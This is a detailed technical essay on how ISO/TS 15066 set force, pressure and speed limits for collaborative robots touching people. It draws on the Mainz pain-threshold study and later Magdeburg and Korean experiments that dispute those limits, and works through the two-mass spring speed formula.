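In 12,047 measurements, including the repeat sessions, the examiners found 16 minor bruises on ten people, eight of them women. They also recorded 173 cases of reddening, which usually faded within minutes, and 12 small grazes. All of these injuries healed completely. Most of the bruises were 1 to 2 centimetres across. The largest measured about 3 by 4 centimetres and was on the thigh of a woman who had pressed the button much too late in an earlier round. The team withdrew another woman from the study after she developed two bruises on the first day.

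The overall rate was about one bruise per 750 presses, but all 16 bruises were on the pelvis, thigh or calf. Ten were on the thigh, or about one for every 42 presses there. Bruising did not always require high force. A 65-year-old woman bruised at the pelvis after two presses of only 14 and 19 newtons.

No bruise or graze appeared after the first press on a point, so Muttray and colleagues think the damage builds up with repetition. They argue that a robot is unlikely to clamp the same body part twice in quick succession, because a company has to investigate the first incident. They conclude that the pain threshold is probably a safe limit for clamping in healthy people.

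That conclusion holds for a press that stops at each person's own threshold, as the researchers specify. If a standard instead set a shared limit of 75 newtons at the thigh, the 75th percentile of thresholds there, a robot could press three quarters of the volunteers harder than their own thresholds. The researchers did not test how that would affect their skin.

### People the study left out

Some people declined to take part because they were afraid of pain, and 77 of the 100 volunteers scored below average for neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. The group was therefore less representative than DGUV's leaflet on the results, *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), suggests by calling it "a representative collective".

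Muttray and colleagues acknowledge the selection but don't think it undermines the results, because people who work with robots are probably less afraid of a mild squeeze too. They offer no data for this. It may be true of people who chose to work with robots, but employers can also assign that work to people who didn't choose it.

The researchers also excluded anyone whose health might affect pain or make the test risky. After screening, they turned away 11 people for reasons including diabetes, numbness after a slipped disc, a tendency to bleed and depression. They did not accept pregnant women or people who took painkillers or drugs that reduce clotting, such as aspirin. These precautions were reasonable for an experiment that causes pain, but factories employ many people with such conditions. The team warns that its results don't apply to people who are ill.

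The plunger was hard and had only one shape, so the experiment gives no thresholds for padded surfaces. Like any algometer experiment, it also gives none for impacts.

### Advice to the standards committee

The researchers left the choice of limits to ISO's committee, writing that they neither could nor wanted to anticipate its decision, and offered only "hints". They suggested that the committee use the values from the non-dominant side and the midline of the body, ignore age and any difference between left and right, and consider peak pressure wherever a person might touch something with edges.

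The team made no recommendation on whether to account for differences by sex and occupation, leaving that decision to the committee. It warned that the pressure data were too uncertain for separate limits. For anyone who wanted separate force limits, it recommended its statistical model over the raw percentiles, which are less stable in small groups.

They did not recommend a percentile either, but supplied tables with several ranges so that the German committee could form its own view. The choice of percentile makes a large difference. At the index fingertip of the non-dominant hand, the limit would be 35 newtons at the 10th percentile, 58 at the median, and 80 at the 75th percentile, which ISO later chose. About nine in ten volunteers would feel no pain below 35 newtons.

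## How ISO/TS 15066 turned pain data into force and speed limits

The Mainz experiment could supply only some of the numbers ISO's committee needed. In ISO/TS 15066, the committee set limits for both clamping and impacts and explained how to convert them into robot speeds. It took the clamping pressures from Mainz and the clamping forces from older literature. For most of the body, it then doubled both to get the impact limits.

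The drafting took six years. *Standardizing Collaborative Robots* (Bouchard, 2016), written by the president of the gripper maker Robotiq, describes a committee with members from 24 countries, including representatives of leading robot manufacturers. The committee kept in close touch with the Mainz team and met at the university in June 2012. A year later, Umbreit announced a new annex based on the interim results, to be revised once the final report was ready. When ISO published the specification in February 2016, the annex of contact limits took up about a third of its 33 pages.

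### Pain or injury

According to Owen-Hill's *How Safety Levels Are Decided for Cobots* (2019), early drafts set the limits at the onset of injury and later drafts set them at the onset of pain. Slides that Matthias presented in June 2013 still used both thresholds. The pain threshold was the highest load a designer should normally accept, and the threshold of minor injury was the highest load acceptable after a single failure. Designers could choose a lower load for ergonomic reasons or a higher one if the risk assessment supported it.

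Pain begins at lower loads than injury, so basing the limits on pain makes robots slower. Esben Østergaard of the manufacturer Universal Robots told a 2018 conference that the limits were "super-conservative, bordering on the ridiculous". At the same event, Jeff Burnstein of the trade association A3 described how a supposedly safe robot had almost broken his hand. Owen-Hill favors the lower limits, citing the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably achievable. That principle supports lowering limits where that is practical, but it doesn't help a committee choose a specific limit.

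KAN (2014), a German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, described a proposal to classify contact below the onset of pain as "harmless", but it wanted standards to define such categories by measured mechanical stress rather than by pain itself. ISO's limits partly do this, since engineers check them by measuring force in newtons and pressure in newtons per square centimetre, without asking workers whether the contact hurt.

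### Where the clamping limits came from

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) reproduces the limits with notes on their origin. Each of the 29 Mainz points has its own pressure limit, set at the 75th percentile of the Mainz results. The force limits cover 12 larger regions and come from a review of about 180 literature sources by DGUV's institute. They mark the onset of injuries below AIS 1, the grade for minor injury.

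The two limits for the same body part prevent different harms. For the hand, the pressure limit is meant to prevent pain and the force limit is meant to prevent slight injury, though a person can feel pain at forces well below those that cause slight injury.

The force limits were not new either. For the skull, face, chest, belly and thigh, they equal the clamping limits that BGIA published in 2009, and the hand limit rose only from 135 to 140 newtons. BGIA had accepted pain and bruises at these forces.

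DGUV's explanation of the force limits is more convincing than other accounts because its institute did the literature review and the values match BGIA's. Bouchard and Control Design both trace the force limits, as well as the pressure limits, to Mainz. Zanella and colleagues write that the tabulated forces typically assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre, which would make them pressure limits in another form. That doesn't fit the numbers well, because at one square centimetre the pressure limits for the hand would give between 190 and 300 newtons, depending on the point, but the force limit is 140.

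The force limit matters most for contact with large or padded surfaces, where DGUV wants it to protect deeper tissue and prevent the robot from knocking anyone over. In 2013, Umbreit listed the tolerable force for flat padded surfaces as an open question. The Mainz experiments could not settle it because they used a small, hard plunger, so the committee had no pain measurements for these contacts.

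DGUV called the force limits "sufficiently conservative" based on previous experience, but announced further research. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), a report on later experiments for DGUV, describes most of the limits in the specification as provisional because ISO's committee had no complete set of verified values when it published them.

### The 75th percentile

At a limit set at the 75th percentile, about three quarters of the people tested had already reported pain. At the chewing muscle, half of the volunteers were in pain by 66 newtons per square centimetre, and ISO's limit is 110. The gap varies from point to point:

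| Body point | Median pain threshold in Mainz (N/cm²) | ISO clamping limit (N/cm²) | Limit divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 66 | 110 | 1.7 |
| Temple | 74 | 110 | 1.5 |
| Abdominal muscle | 84 | 140 | 1.7 |
| Breastbone | 95 | 120 | 1.3 |
| Back of hand (non-dominant) | 141 | 190 | 1.3 |
| Thigh muscle | 125 | 250 | 2.0 |
| Index fingertip (non-dominant) | 185 | 270 | 1.5 |

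This is hard to reconcile with what Bouchard describes as a central idea of the specification, that incidental contact "shall not result in pain or injury". Preventing pain in nine in ten of the volunteers would require a limit of 34 at the chewing muscle, less than a third of the actual figure. Probably more than three quarters of women would feel pain at the actual limit, since the women tested in Mainz had lower thresholds on average than the men.

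The people involved said little about why they chose this percentile. DGUV's leaflet on the Mainz results, *Mechanische Beanspruchungsgrenzen des Menschen (Schmerzschwellen)* (2015), says only that specific pressures were "selected" from the distribution for the standards work. DGUV named the third quartile two years later, also without giving a reason. Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group, called the limits "conservative values for threshold to pain" in the talk covered by Control Design. The article's description of such contact, "It doesn't hurt, but it might," is closer to the data.

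There is a reasonable case for the 75th percentile, though the committee is not on record as making it. The volunteers pressed the button at the first hint of pain, so somewhat more force may cause only moderate pain. Contact is also supposed to be rare, and a limit that spared almost everyone would make many robots too slow to be useful. If the aim is to prevent injury, with pain as an early warning, a limit at which contact hurts most people a little could be acceptable.

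But that claim is different from saying that contact is painless, and the evidence for it is incomplete because Muttray and colleagues did not test sensitive people at pressures up to the group's 75th percentile. Random errors in the pressure estimates also tend to widen the spread of results, making upper percentiles too high.

The difference matters when companies explain the limits to workers. Dave Smith, a safety expert at Honda Canada who contributed to the specification, told Bouchard that Honda had shown its workers the draft to explain what kept them safe around robots that stop but stay powered. Honda planned to do the same for robots that may touch people, and those workers should hear that a contact within the limits may well hurt.

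### Doubling the limits for impacts

Because people tolerate brief contact better, the committee set the impact limit at twice the clamping limit, for both force and pressure, in every region except the skull, forehead and face. The hand's force limit, for example, is 140 newtons for clamping and 280 newtons for impact.

DGUV traces the factor to a 1997 Japanese pain study by Yamada and colleagues and a 2003 paper by Mewes and Mauser on limiting forces at crushing points. It reports that the multipliers in the literature are at least two, and usually higher. The committee therefore took the low end of the published range, the cautious choice given the available evidence.

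The supporting evidence was limited. Both publications already existed in 2013, when Umbreit still listed the effect of a blow's duration as unknown. Yamada's team may also have measured pain tolerance, and its ratio between impact and clamping might not hold for the onset of pain.

The specification counts a contact as transient if it lasts less than half a second, according to Zanella and colleagues. A sharp knock that peaks within 10 milliseconds therefore gets the same factor of two as a shove lasting 400 milliseconds, although Behrens and Pliske expected pain thresholds to rise as contact gets shorter. In 2016, nobody knew what share of people would feel pain at the doubled limits. The share would still be three quarters only if every volunteer's threshold doubled in an impact. Later experiments measured this directly.

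BGIA had set stricter impact limits than ISO for most of the body. It allowed 180 newtons for the hand and 250 for the thigh, where ISO allows 280 and 440. ISO is stricter about the head. BGIA had permitted impacts of 175 newtons to the skull and 90 to the face, but DGUV's reproduction of ISO's table lists the multiplier for both as "none", which leaves only the clamping limits of 130 newtons for the skull and 65 for the face.

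DGUV doesn't want engineers to rely on those figures in normal work. Companies should lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head, even under foreseeable misuse. If they cannot fully rule out such contact, they must minimize and measure it. The robot must never touch the eyes or the larynx. The table has no equivalent of BGIA's limit for the front of the neck and larynx, and its "neck" entry covers only the sides and nape.

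### From a force limit to a speed limit

The specification converts a force limit into a speed limit using the model of two masses and a spring. Let $m_R$ be the effective mass of the robot, $m_H$ the effective mass of the body part, $k$ the stiffness of the tissue, and $v$ the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other.

When they touch, the spring starts to compress. The robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed, $v_*$. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force is greatest. Momentum stays the same throughout, so

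$$m_R v = (m_R+m_H)\,v_*$$

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The missing energy is in the spring:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m_R v^2-\tfrac{1}{2}(m_R+m_H)v_*^2=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2$$

A spring under force $F$ stores an energy of $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal, with $F$ as the force limit, gives the highest permitted speed:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}$$

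This is the formula for peak force from the German crash tests, solved for speed. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) and *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) give equivalent versions. Zanella and colleagues also derive it, but the last form of their equation has a misprint, with the stored energy $U$ in place of $\sqrt{2U}$.

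The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit and inversely proportional to the square root of the body part's stiffness. For the same force limit, a body part four times as stiff has half the permitted speed.

### A free hand and a trapped hand

The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so a robot with 24 kilograms of moving parts and a 3-kilogram load has an estimated effective mass of 15 kilograms. For the hand, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list a clamping limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. DGUV gives the same force and stiffness.

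If the hand is free, the impact limit of 280 newtons applies:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{280}{\sqrt{75{,}000}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{15}+\frac{1}{0.6}}\approx 1.35\ \text{m/s}$$

That is about walking pace. In the model, the force peaks after roughly 4 milliseconds, when the tissue has compressed by 3.7 millimetres. The robot carries 13.6 joules of kinetic energy, but only about 0.5 joules go into the tissue because the hand is light and the robot knocks it out of the way.

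A hand against a table can't move away. Zanella and colleagues represent this by making the body's mass infinite, which removes the term $1/m_H$. With the clamping limit of 140 newtons, the result is

$$v_{\max}=\frac{140}{\sqrt{75{,}000}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{15}}\approx 0.13\ \text{m/s}$$

The permitted speed is about ten times lower. The smaller force limit accounts for a factor of two, and the hand's inability to recoil accounts for the remaining factor of five.

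The reviewers suggest using an infinite mass for a trapped body part. They point out that ISO's formula has no separate version for this case, and that the specification changes only the force limit. An engineer who put 140 newtons into the formula but kept the hand's mass at 0.6 kilograms would get 0.67 metres per second. At that speed, the model predicts a force of about 710 newtons on a trapped hand, five times the limit.

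The trapped-hand figure also depends on whether a short peak in force is allowed at the start of a clamp. DGUV allows one if it stays within the impact limit. If the robot then reduces its force to 140 newtons in time, the permitted speed would be 0.26 metres per second.

The same 15-kilogram robot may hit other body parts at these speeds if they are free to recoil as the specification assumes:

| Body region | Impact force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Highest speed (m/s) |
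|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Neck (sides and nape) | 300 | 50 | 1.2 | 1.27 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 300 | 30 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Abdomen | 220 | 10 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Thighs and knees | 440 | 50 | 75 | 0.56 |
| Chest | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Lower legs | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.30 |

ISO/TS 15066 sets low speed limits for contact with the legs partly because it assigns them the mass of the whole body. Zanella and colleagues explain that a standing person has their weight on their legs and can't easily pull them back.

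The formula permits a worryingly high speed for contact with the neck, more than twice the limit for the chest, mostly because the specification gives the neck an effective mass of only 1.2 kilograms. This is a good reason to follow DGUV's advice and keep the neck out of the robot's reach, whatever speed the formula allows.

### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 1.35 metres per second for a free hand depends on several assumptions:

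- **The hand is still.** The formula limits the speed at which hand and robot approach each other. If someone reaches towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the robot may move at only 0.35.
- **The hand moves alone.** If a stiff wrist raises the effective mass to the forearm's 2 kilograms, the limit drops to 0.77 metres per second.
- **Tissue acts like an ideal spring.** If it stiffens as it compresses, the force could exceed the limit at the calculated speed.
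- **The robot's surface is rigid.** Padding would lower the overall stiffness and make a higher speed acceptable.
- **The motors add nothing to the blow.** This is plausible for a few milliseconds, but a robot can keep pushing on a trapped hand, so it also needs a limit on its sustained force.
- **The robot's effective mass is the same in every pose.** In reality it depends on the position of the arm and the direction of the blow, and the specification's estimate can be too high or too low.

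ISO also assumes that the collision is fully inelastic, meaning that the robot and hand do not bounce apart. Benzi and colleagues call this highly conservative because most real collisions involve some bounce. Zanella and colleagues reply that the force peaks before any bounce begins, so the bounce can't change the limit. Zanella and colleagues are right within the spring model, and allowing for a bounce would not justify a higher speed.

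DGUV reports that swapping the springs in its test instrument changed the measured forces only slightly, although by the formula a spring three times as stiff should raise the peak force by about 73% at the same speed. DGUV doesn't explain the difference. Many of the contacts that matter in practice are clamps, where the robot's force control may determine the peak force more than the tissue does.

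If an edge touches the hand, engineers can convert the pressure limit to a force limit by multiplying it by the contact area, then put that force into the formula. For the back of the non-dominant hand, the impact limit is 380 newtons per square centimetre. Over a contact area of 0.25 square centimetres, that gives a force limit of 95 newtons, and the permitted speed falls to 0.46 metres per second.

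This multiplication assumes that the pressure is even across the surface, but the Mainz limits are peak pressures. At the chewing muscle, multiplying the Mainz plunger's area of 1.9 square centimetres by the pressure limit of 110 newtons per square centimetre gives 209 newtons. The force limit for the face is only 65 newtons, so an engineer would use that instead. In the experiment, 95% of the volunteers felt pain at or below 31 newtons.

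An engineer relying on this calculation alone could therefore approve a contact that presses more than twice as hard as one that hurt nearly everybody. A pressure film would probably reveal the problem, because it records the pressure peaks under the edges. For contacts without a track record, DGUV tells companies to measure both force and pressure, and a contact that exceeds either limit fails.

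## Repeat experiments that disputed the limits

BGHM, the insurer that had paid some of the Mainz volunteers, later hired Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, to measure how hard a blow must be before it hurts and how much force people tolerate from a blunt, padded surface. The Mainz experiment had left out both measurements, and nobody had good data on them. The institute tested volunteers from 2015 to 2019. It originally aimed to complete ISO's table of limits, but it also advised standards bodies to replace the Mainz pressures.

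*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske, Umbreit and colleagues, 2022) reports about 29,000 observations on 112 people at 28 of ISO's 29 body points. The team's physicians ruled out the neck muscle because a load on the nerves beside it might make a volunteer faint. Funding arrived irregularly, so the team ran different tests on each of five separate groups. Any single limit is therefore based on at most 41 people, and the limits for blows to the head are based on 20.

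### Presses and pendulum blows

For the clamping tests, the team borrowed the Mainz algometer from DGUV's institute. An operator turned a crank that pushed the plunger forward at one millimetre per second, and the volunteer stopped it at the first slight pain. The team measured pressure limits with a copy of the hard Mainz plunger. For force limits, they used a round foam pad 3 centimetres across, because foam spreads the load and prevents pressure peaks.

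To test impacts, the team swung a pendulum at volunteers. It weighed about 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms, roughly the range of a collaborative robot's effective mass, and could reach 1.25 metres per second. The team raised the speed by 0.05 metres per second with each blow (0.01 for the head) until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow.

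This procedure can't find the exact threshold. If a blow of 100 newtons was painless and the next, at 110, hurt, the team recorded 105. If even the fastest blow didn't hurt, the team recorded its force, which understates the person's threshold.

The examiners saw no injuries, not even bruises. According to Behrens and Pliske, the team also found no significant difference in pain sensitivity between industrial workers and other people, and it stopped recruiting a fixed share of manual workers. This finding weakens the Mainz suggestion that metalworkers are less sensitive to pain, though the Magdeburg groups were small.

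### Checking the factor of two

ISO had assumed that people tolerate twice as much force and pressure in an impact as in a clamp. Behrens and colleagues compared the 75th percentiles of their results and found impact-to-clamp ratios of 1.1 to 2.7 for force, with an average of 1.8, and 1.4 to 5.6 for pressure, with an average of 2.8. Their published table of limits gives lower pressure ratios, from 1.2 to 4.7 with an average of 2.3.

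The average force ratio is close to two, but one factor doesn't suit the whole body. In the table, the force ratio reaches two at only five of 24 places, four on the hand, and is about 1.2 at the deltoid muscle of the shoulder. For most of the body, doubling the force limit sets it too high if the aim is to keep the same share of people free of pain. The pressure ratio is at least two at 15 of the 24 places, so doubling the pressure limit is often cautious, provided that the clamping limit is right.

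The experiment also gives an idea of how many people would feel pain at ISO's doubled force limits:

| Body point | ISO impact force limit (N) | Magdeburg 75th percentile (N) | Highest threshold recorded in Magdeburg (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal muscle | 220 | 90 | 183 |
| Breastbone | 280 | 110 | 240 |
| Deltoid muscle | 300 | 110 | 232 |
| Thigh muscle | 440 | 200 | 534 |
| Middle of shin | 260 | 260 | 665 |
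| Back of hand (non-dominant) | 280 | 250 | 584 |
| Index fingertip (non-dominant) | 280 | 390 | 710 |

At all eight points tested on the neck, back, shoulders, chest, belly and upper arms, the highest recorded pain threshold was below ISO's limit. Some of those highest values may come from people who felt no pain at the pendulum's top speed, but a blow at ISO's limit would clearly hurt nearly everyone at these points. At the fingertip, a blow at the limit would hurt slightly fewer than half of people.

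ISO's force limits come from data on minor injuries, not pain, so these results don't show that the limits fail to prevent injury.

### Why the Magdeburg team rejected the Mainz pressures

The team also repeated the Mainz clamping test on a control group of five women and six men, to check that its procedure gave comparable results. Using the same device and plunger shape, it measured much lower pressures. After adjusting for the share of men and women, Behrens and colleagues found that the Mainz 90th percentiles were on average about 2.8 times their own. The gap was widest at the abdominal muscle, where the Mainz value was 335 newtons per square centimetre and the Magdeburg value was 49. At the pelvic bone, the Mainz value was slightly lower than the Magdeburg value.

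The two teams' forces agreed much better than their pressures. Unusually sensitive volunteers or a stricter definition of pain would have lowered both, so these probably don't explain the disagreement. The teams seem to have pressed people about equally hard but reported different pressures under the plunger. Behrens and Pliske suggest that the Mainz team may have analysed its data differently.

Errors are most likely in the conversion of film readings to peak pressures. Like the Mainz team, the Magdeburg researchers had to estimate the pressure at the plunger's corners and scale the readings. This correction was sometimes very large in Mainz. The Magdeburg team began a computer simulation of the corners but ran out of money, and Behrens and colleagues admit that they don't know whether their own estimates are correct.

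They also argue that the Mainz figure for the abdomen is physically implausible. A pressure of 335 newtons per square centimetre over even one square centimetre of the plunger would require about 335 newtons of force, but the Mainz team reported only 36. This argument assumes that soft tissue spreads the load evenly. The Mainz researchers had found most of the force at the edges and corners, so the calculation alone doesn't refute their figure.

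The impact tests provide a better argument. Behrens and Pliske compared the Mainz clamping limits with their own impact limits and found that the clamping limit was higher at 19 of the 29 points. At the thigh, for example, the clamping limit was 250 newtons per square centimetre and the impact limit was 160. If both figures were right, people would tolerate less pressure in a brief blow than in a slow squeeze, which contradicts the earlier studies and the team's own force measurements. The impact results come from larger groups, so this argument doesn't rely on the 11 people in the control group, though it does rely on how the Magdeburg team handled the film.

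The journal article by Geissler and colleagues also appears to mislabel its percentiles. Behrens and colleagues noticed that its 80th percentiles are identical to the 90th percentiles in the Mainz team's 2014 report, and treated them as 90th percentiles. The mistake can't explain the dispute, since reading the figures as 80th percentiles would make the gap even larger. It also doesn't seem to have affected ISO's limits, which are well below the disputed figures.

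The Mainz team does not appear to have published a reply. The Mainz and Magdeburg papers do appear to share an author, however. Matthias Umbreit, who worked for one of the insurers, co-wrote the Mainz article, and the Magdeburg paper lists an M. Umbreit.

Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz limits do not represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they "strongly recommend" using the control group's values in future standards. Their criticism is more convincing than the values they propose, because 11 people are too few for a stable 75th percentile. The proposed clamping limit for the pelvic bone fell from 240 newtons per square centimetre in the 2019 report to 140 in the 2022 paper, which fitted a statistical model to the data.

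Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the gap. Behrens and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for their 75th percentiles, and ISO's limit is above the upper end of the interval at 20 of 24 places on the body, using the non-dominant side for the hand. These intervals account for the small number of volunteers but not for a systematic error in the pressure readings, and testing for such an error required a third laboratory.

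### The Korean trials

Researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea ran three relevant trials. All the volunteers were men, and most were young.

Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 men aged 20 to 50, two thirds of them under 30. They used their own machine to press 15 of the Mainz points with a plunger of the same area as Mainz's. They set the threshold at a pain rating of 4 to 5 out of 10, which they explained to volunteers as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. At 14 of the 15 points, all but the back of the hand, the 75th percentile was lower than ISO's limit. The Mainz volunteers had stopped at barely noticeable pain, so the Korean pressures should have been higher, especially since the Korean study included no women.

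*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 men in their twenties at all 29 points. Each volunteer signalled when the pressure became painful, and the operator then kept pressing until the volunteer could bear no more. At every point, the 75th percentile for pain onset was below ISO's pressure limit.

The table compares the 75th percentiles for clamping pressure, in newtons per square centimetre. The ranges in brackets are the Magdeburg confidence intervals.

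| Body point | ISO limit (from Mainz) | Magdeburg control group | Korea, 2019 | Korea, 2022 (onset of pain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 113 (57–252) | 124 | 61 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 54 (37–81) | 91 | 39 |
| Palm (non-dominant) | 260 | 59 (45–78) | 119 | 88 |
| Back of hand (non-dominant) | 190 | 171 (114–276) | 234 | 148 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 74 (52–106) | 94 | 71 |
| Middle of shin | 220 | 132 (85–205) | 145 | 87 |

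The four sets of results are fairly close at the back of the hand, where the bone is near the surface. At the abdomen, palm and thigh, which have more soft tissue, the Mainz values are higher than the other three sets. ISO's pressure limits for soft parts of the body are therefore likely too high for their stated percentile, perhaps by a factor of two or three. The true values are less certain because the newer experiments also disagree with each other. The two Korean trials, from the same university, differ by a factor of two at the forehead and abdomen, partly because they used different definitions of the onset of pain.

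Most of the pain thresholds in newer studies are lower than ISO's pressure limits, so using them would make robots slower. Zanella and colleagues welcome these studies as an improvement on ISO's "worst-case" limits, but "worst-case" doesn't accurately describe the pressure limits.

The third Korean trial, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), tested impacts, and Behrens was a co-author. The researchers swung a 13-kilogram pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32. They had wanted to include women, but too few applied. The pendulum struck with either a round-edged wedge or part of a cylinder with a radius of 4 centimetres, both made of aluminium and shaped to resemble the outside of common robots.

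The team did not strap the arm or leg in place, as the Magdeburg team had, because a worker's body would be free to move. Their 75th percentiles were between ISO's impact force limits and the Magdeburg results. The wedge hurt at lower forces than the cylinder, so the team doubts that one force limit per body part can cover robots of every shape. The difference from Magdeburg could come from the shape, the straps or the absence of women, and the trial can't separate these causes. The pressure film gave no reliable readings in such short contacts, so the trial can't help settle the dispute with Mainz.

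### How much the percentile matters

All these comparisons use the 75th percentile because ISO did. The Magdeburg model makes it possible to calculate other percentiles. For clamping the pelvic bone with the foam pad, in a group that is 70% male, it gives

$$\ln F = 3.96 + 0.36\times 0.7 + 0.30\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $F$ is the force in newtons and $q$ is the share of people who feel pain at or below that force. The first number sets the level for women. The second term raises it for the share of men in the group, since men tolerated more force at this point, and the third describes how much people differ.

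For the 75th percentile, $q$ is 0.75, so $q/(1-q)$ is 3 and its logarithm is about 1.1. The right-hand side comes to 4.54, which corresponds to 94 newtons. Other choices give these limits:

| Share of people who would feel pain at the limit | Limit (N) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 28 |
| 10% | 35 |
| 50% | 67 |
| 75% | 94 |
| 90% | 130 |

A committee that wanted to spare 95% of people pain would have to set the limit at 28 newtons, less than a third of the value at the 75th percentile. In ISO's spring model, a robot's permitted speed would fall by the same proportion. The uncertainty from the small sample matters much less, because the 95% confidence interval for the 75th percentile runs from 78 to 112 newtons.

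The model also predicts that at a limit of 94 newtons, about 87% of women and 68% of men would feel pain. The limit would have to be 73 newtons to keep the share of women who feel pain to three quarters. Behrens and colleagues chose a group that was 70% male to reflect European manufacturing, where they say women make up less than 30% of the workforce. In a workplace staffed mostly by women, the 94-newton limit would hurt a larger share of workers.

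ISO's clamping force limit for the pelvis is 180 newtons. According to the model, about 96% of people would feel pain at that force.

### Pain or bruising as the limit

Better measurements of pain won't produce the right limits if pain is the wrong endpoint. Behrens and colleagues call for a wide discussion of whether limits should be based on pain, because early studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the pain limit. Pain-based limits would therefore make robots much slower than is necessary to prevent visible injury.

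Adopting the Magdeburg pain limit would slow robots considerably. Under ISO's present impact force limit for the chest, 280 newtons, a robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms can move at 0.54 metres per second, according to the spring model. The Magdeburg limit of 110 newtons would reduce that to 0.21 metres per second, slower than the 0.25 in ISO's 2006 standard, which the German crash testers had called unnecessarily restrictive. A limit of 330 newtons, three times the pain limit, would allow 0.63 metres per second.

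The Magdeburg institute had seen this problem from the start. Demaitre (2016), in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*, reported that the team considered the onset of pain an unsuitable threshold because it would make robots slow and less useful. Injury limits have other advantages. Pain depends partly on a person's emotional state, whereas a doctor can examine a bruise. Many people would also accept rare, brief pain that does no damage, as they do when they bump into a table.

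Han and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to set the limit at the most pain a person can bear. In their trial, the 75th percentile of the force that caused this much pain was above ISO's clamping force limit at every point except the pelvic bone. Few volunteers bruised, and a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. The paper reports no severe skin reactions, but two of the reactions in its example photographs are captioned as severe. Han and colleagues, two of whom worked for a company called Safetics, conclude that such a limit would raise productivity at little extra risk.

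A more basic objection to their proposal is that a limit at the 75th percentile of bearable pain would let the robot press as hard as, or harder than, three quarters of the volunteers could stand. The volunteers also knew they could stop the machine at any moment. A worker whose hand is trapped may not be able to, and few employers could justify such a limit to their staff.

The best argument for a pain limit is that researchers know much less about bruising than about pain. An ethics committee will more readily approve an experiment that stops at slight pain than one that continues until someone is injured. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) describes a pilot study of injury, supported by the robot manufacturer KUKA and the carmaker Daimler, with groups of only 14, 4 and 3 people. The team struck participants' arms and hands with the pendulum, increasing the speed until a bruise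 or swelling appeared and waiting more than a week between increases. A ratio found on a few people's arms may not hold for the belly or the shin.

The pilot also showed that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) detected injuries more reliably than visual checks of the skin, which sometimes missed them. The pain experiments in Mainz and Magdeburg relied on visual checks, so they may have missed some damage below the surface. One line in the slides puts the pain thresholds above the injury thresholds. This is probably a mistake, since the 2022 paper puts injury well above pain.

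A pain limit also protects people whom the experiments left out. One Mainz volunteer bruised after two very light presses, even though the researchers had excluded anyone with a tendency to bleed. A limit set where healthy volunteers begin to bruise would leave no margin for people who bruise or bleed more easily. Park and colleagues similarly explain that ISO prefers pain because accurate data on mild injuries don't exist, experiments to collect them raise ethical problems, and pain occurs before injury.

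For now, pain is the better basis for limits on contacts that workers will meet regularly, because work that hurts every day is bad even if it leaves no marks. The case for a higher limit is stronger for rare accidents, such as a blow that happens only when a sensor fails. ISO's draft report on machinery similarly allows more force where contact is infrequent. A committee would need injury data from many more people, and from more of the body than the arm and hand, before it could do the same for robots.

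## Tests on working robots and the 2025 revision

Better limits would not help much if different engineers applied them inconsistently. Engineers have to decide which limit covers a collision and then show that the robot stays below it.

### Letting the robot hit an instrument

To test an installed robot, an engineer puts an instrument where a person's hand or shoulder could be and lets the robot run into it. In the usual design, a plate rests on a spring above a force sensor. The spring is about as stiff as the body part (75 newtons per millimetre for a hand), and a rubbery pad on the plate imitates soft tissue. A pressure film on the pad shows where the force is concentrated.

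The instrument records force over time. Its software compares the short peak at the start with the impact limit, and the force that remains afterwards with the clamping limit. The 2022 paper *ISO/TS 15066*, by Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, points out that this comparison ignores whether the person could have moved away.

ISO gave no specific guidance on testing when it published its limits in 2016, according to Sirris. The US robotics association RIA (2018) published its own methods two years later. In *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems*, Rathmair, Haspl and Hofbaur (2021) wrote that there was still no uniform procedure. They proposed three rounds of experiments to compare results between laboratories, and used a case study to refine the participating laboratories' measurements. In *Analysis of interlaboratory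 safety related tests*, Scibilia and Valori also compared laboratories to find out how much results vary when the same test is done under slightly different conditions. They considered the procedure still unclear for companies that wanted to assess their own robots.

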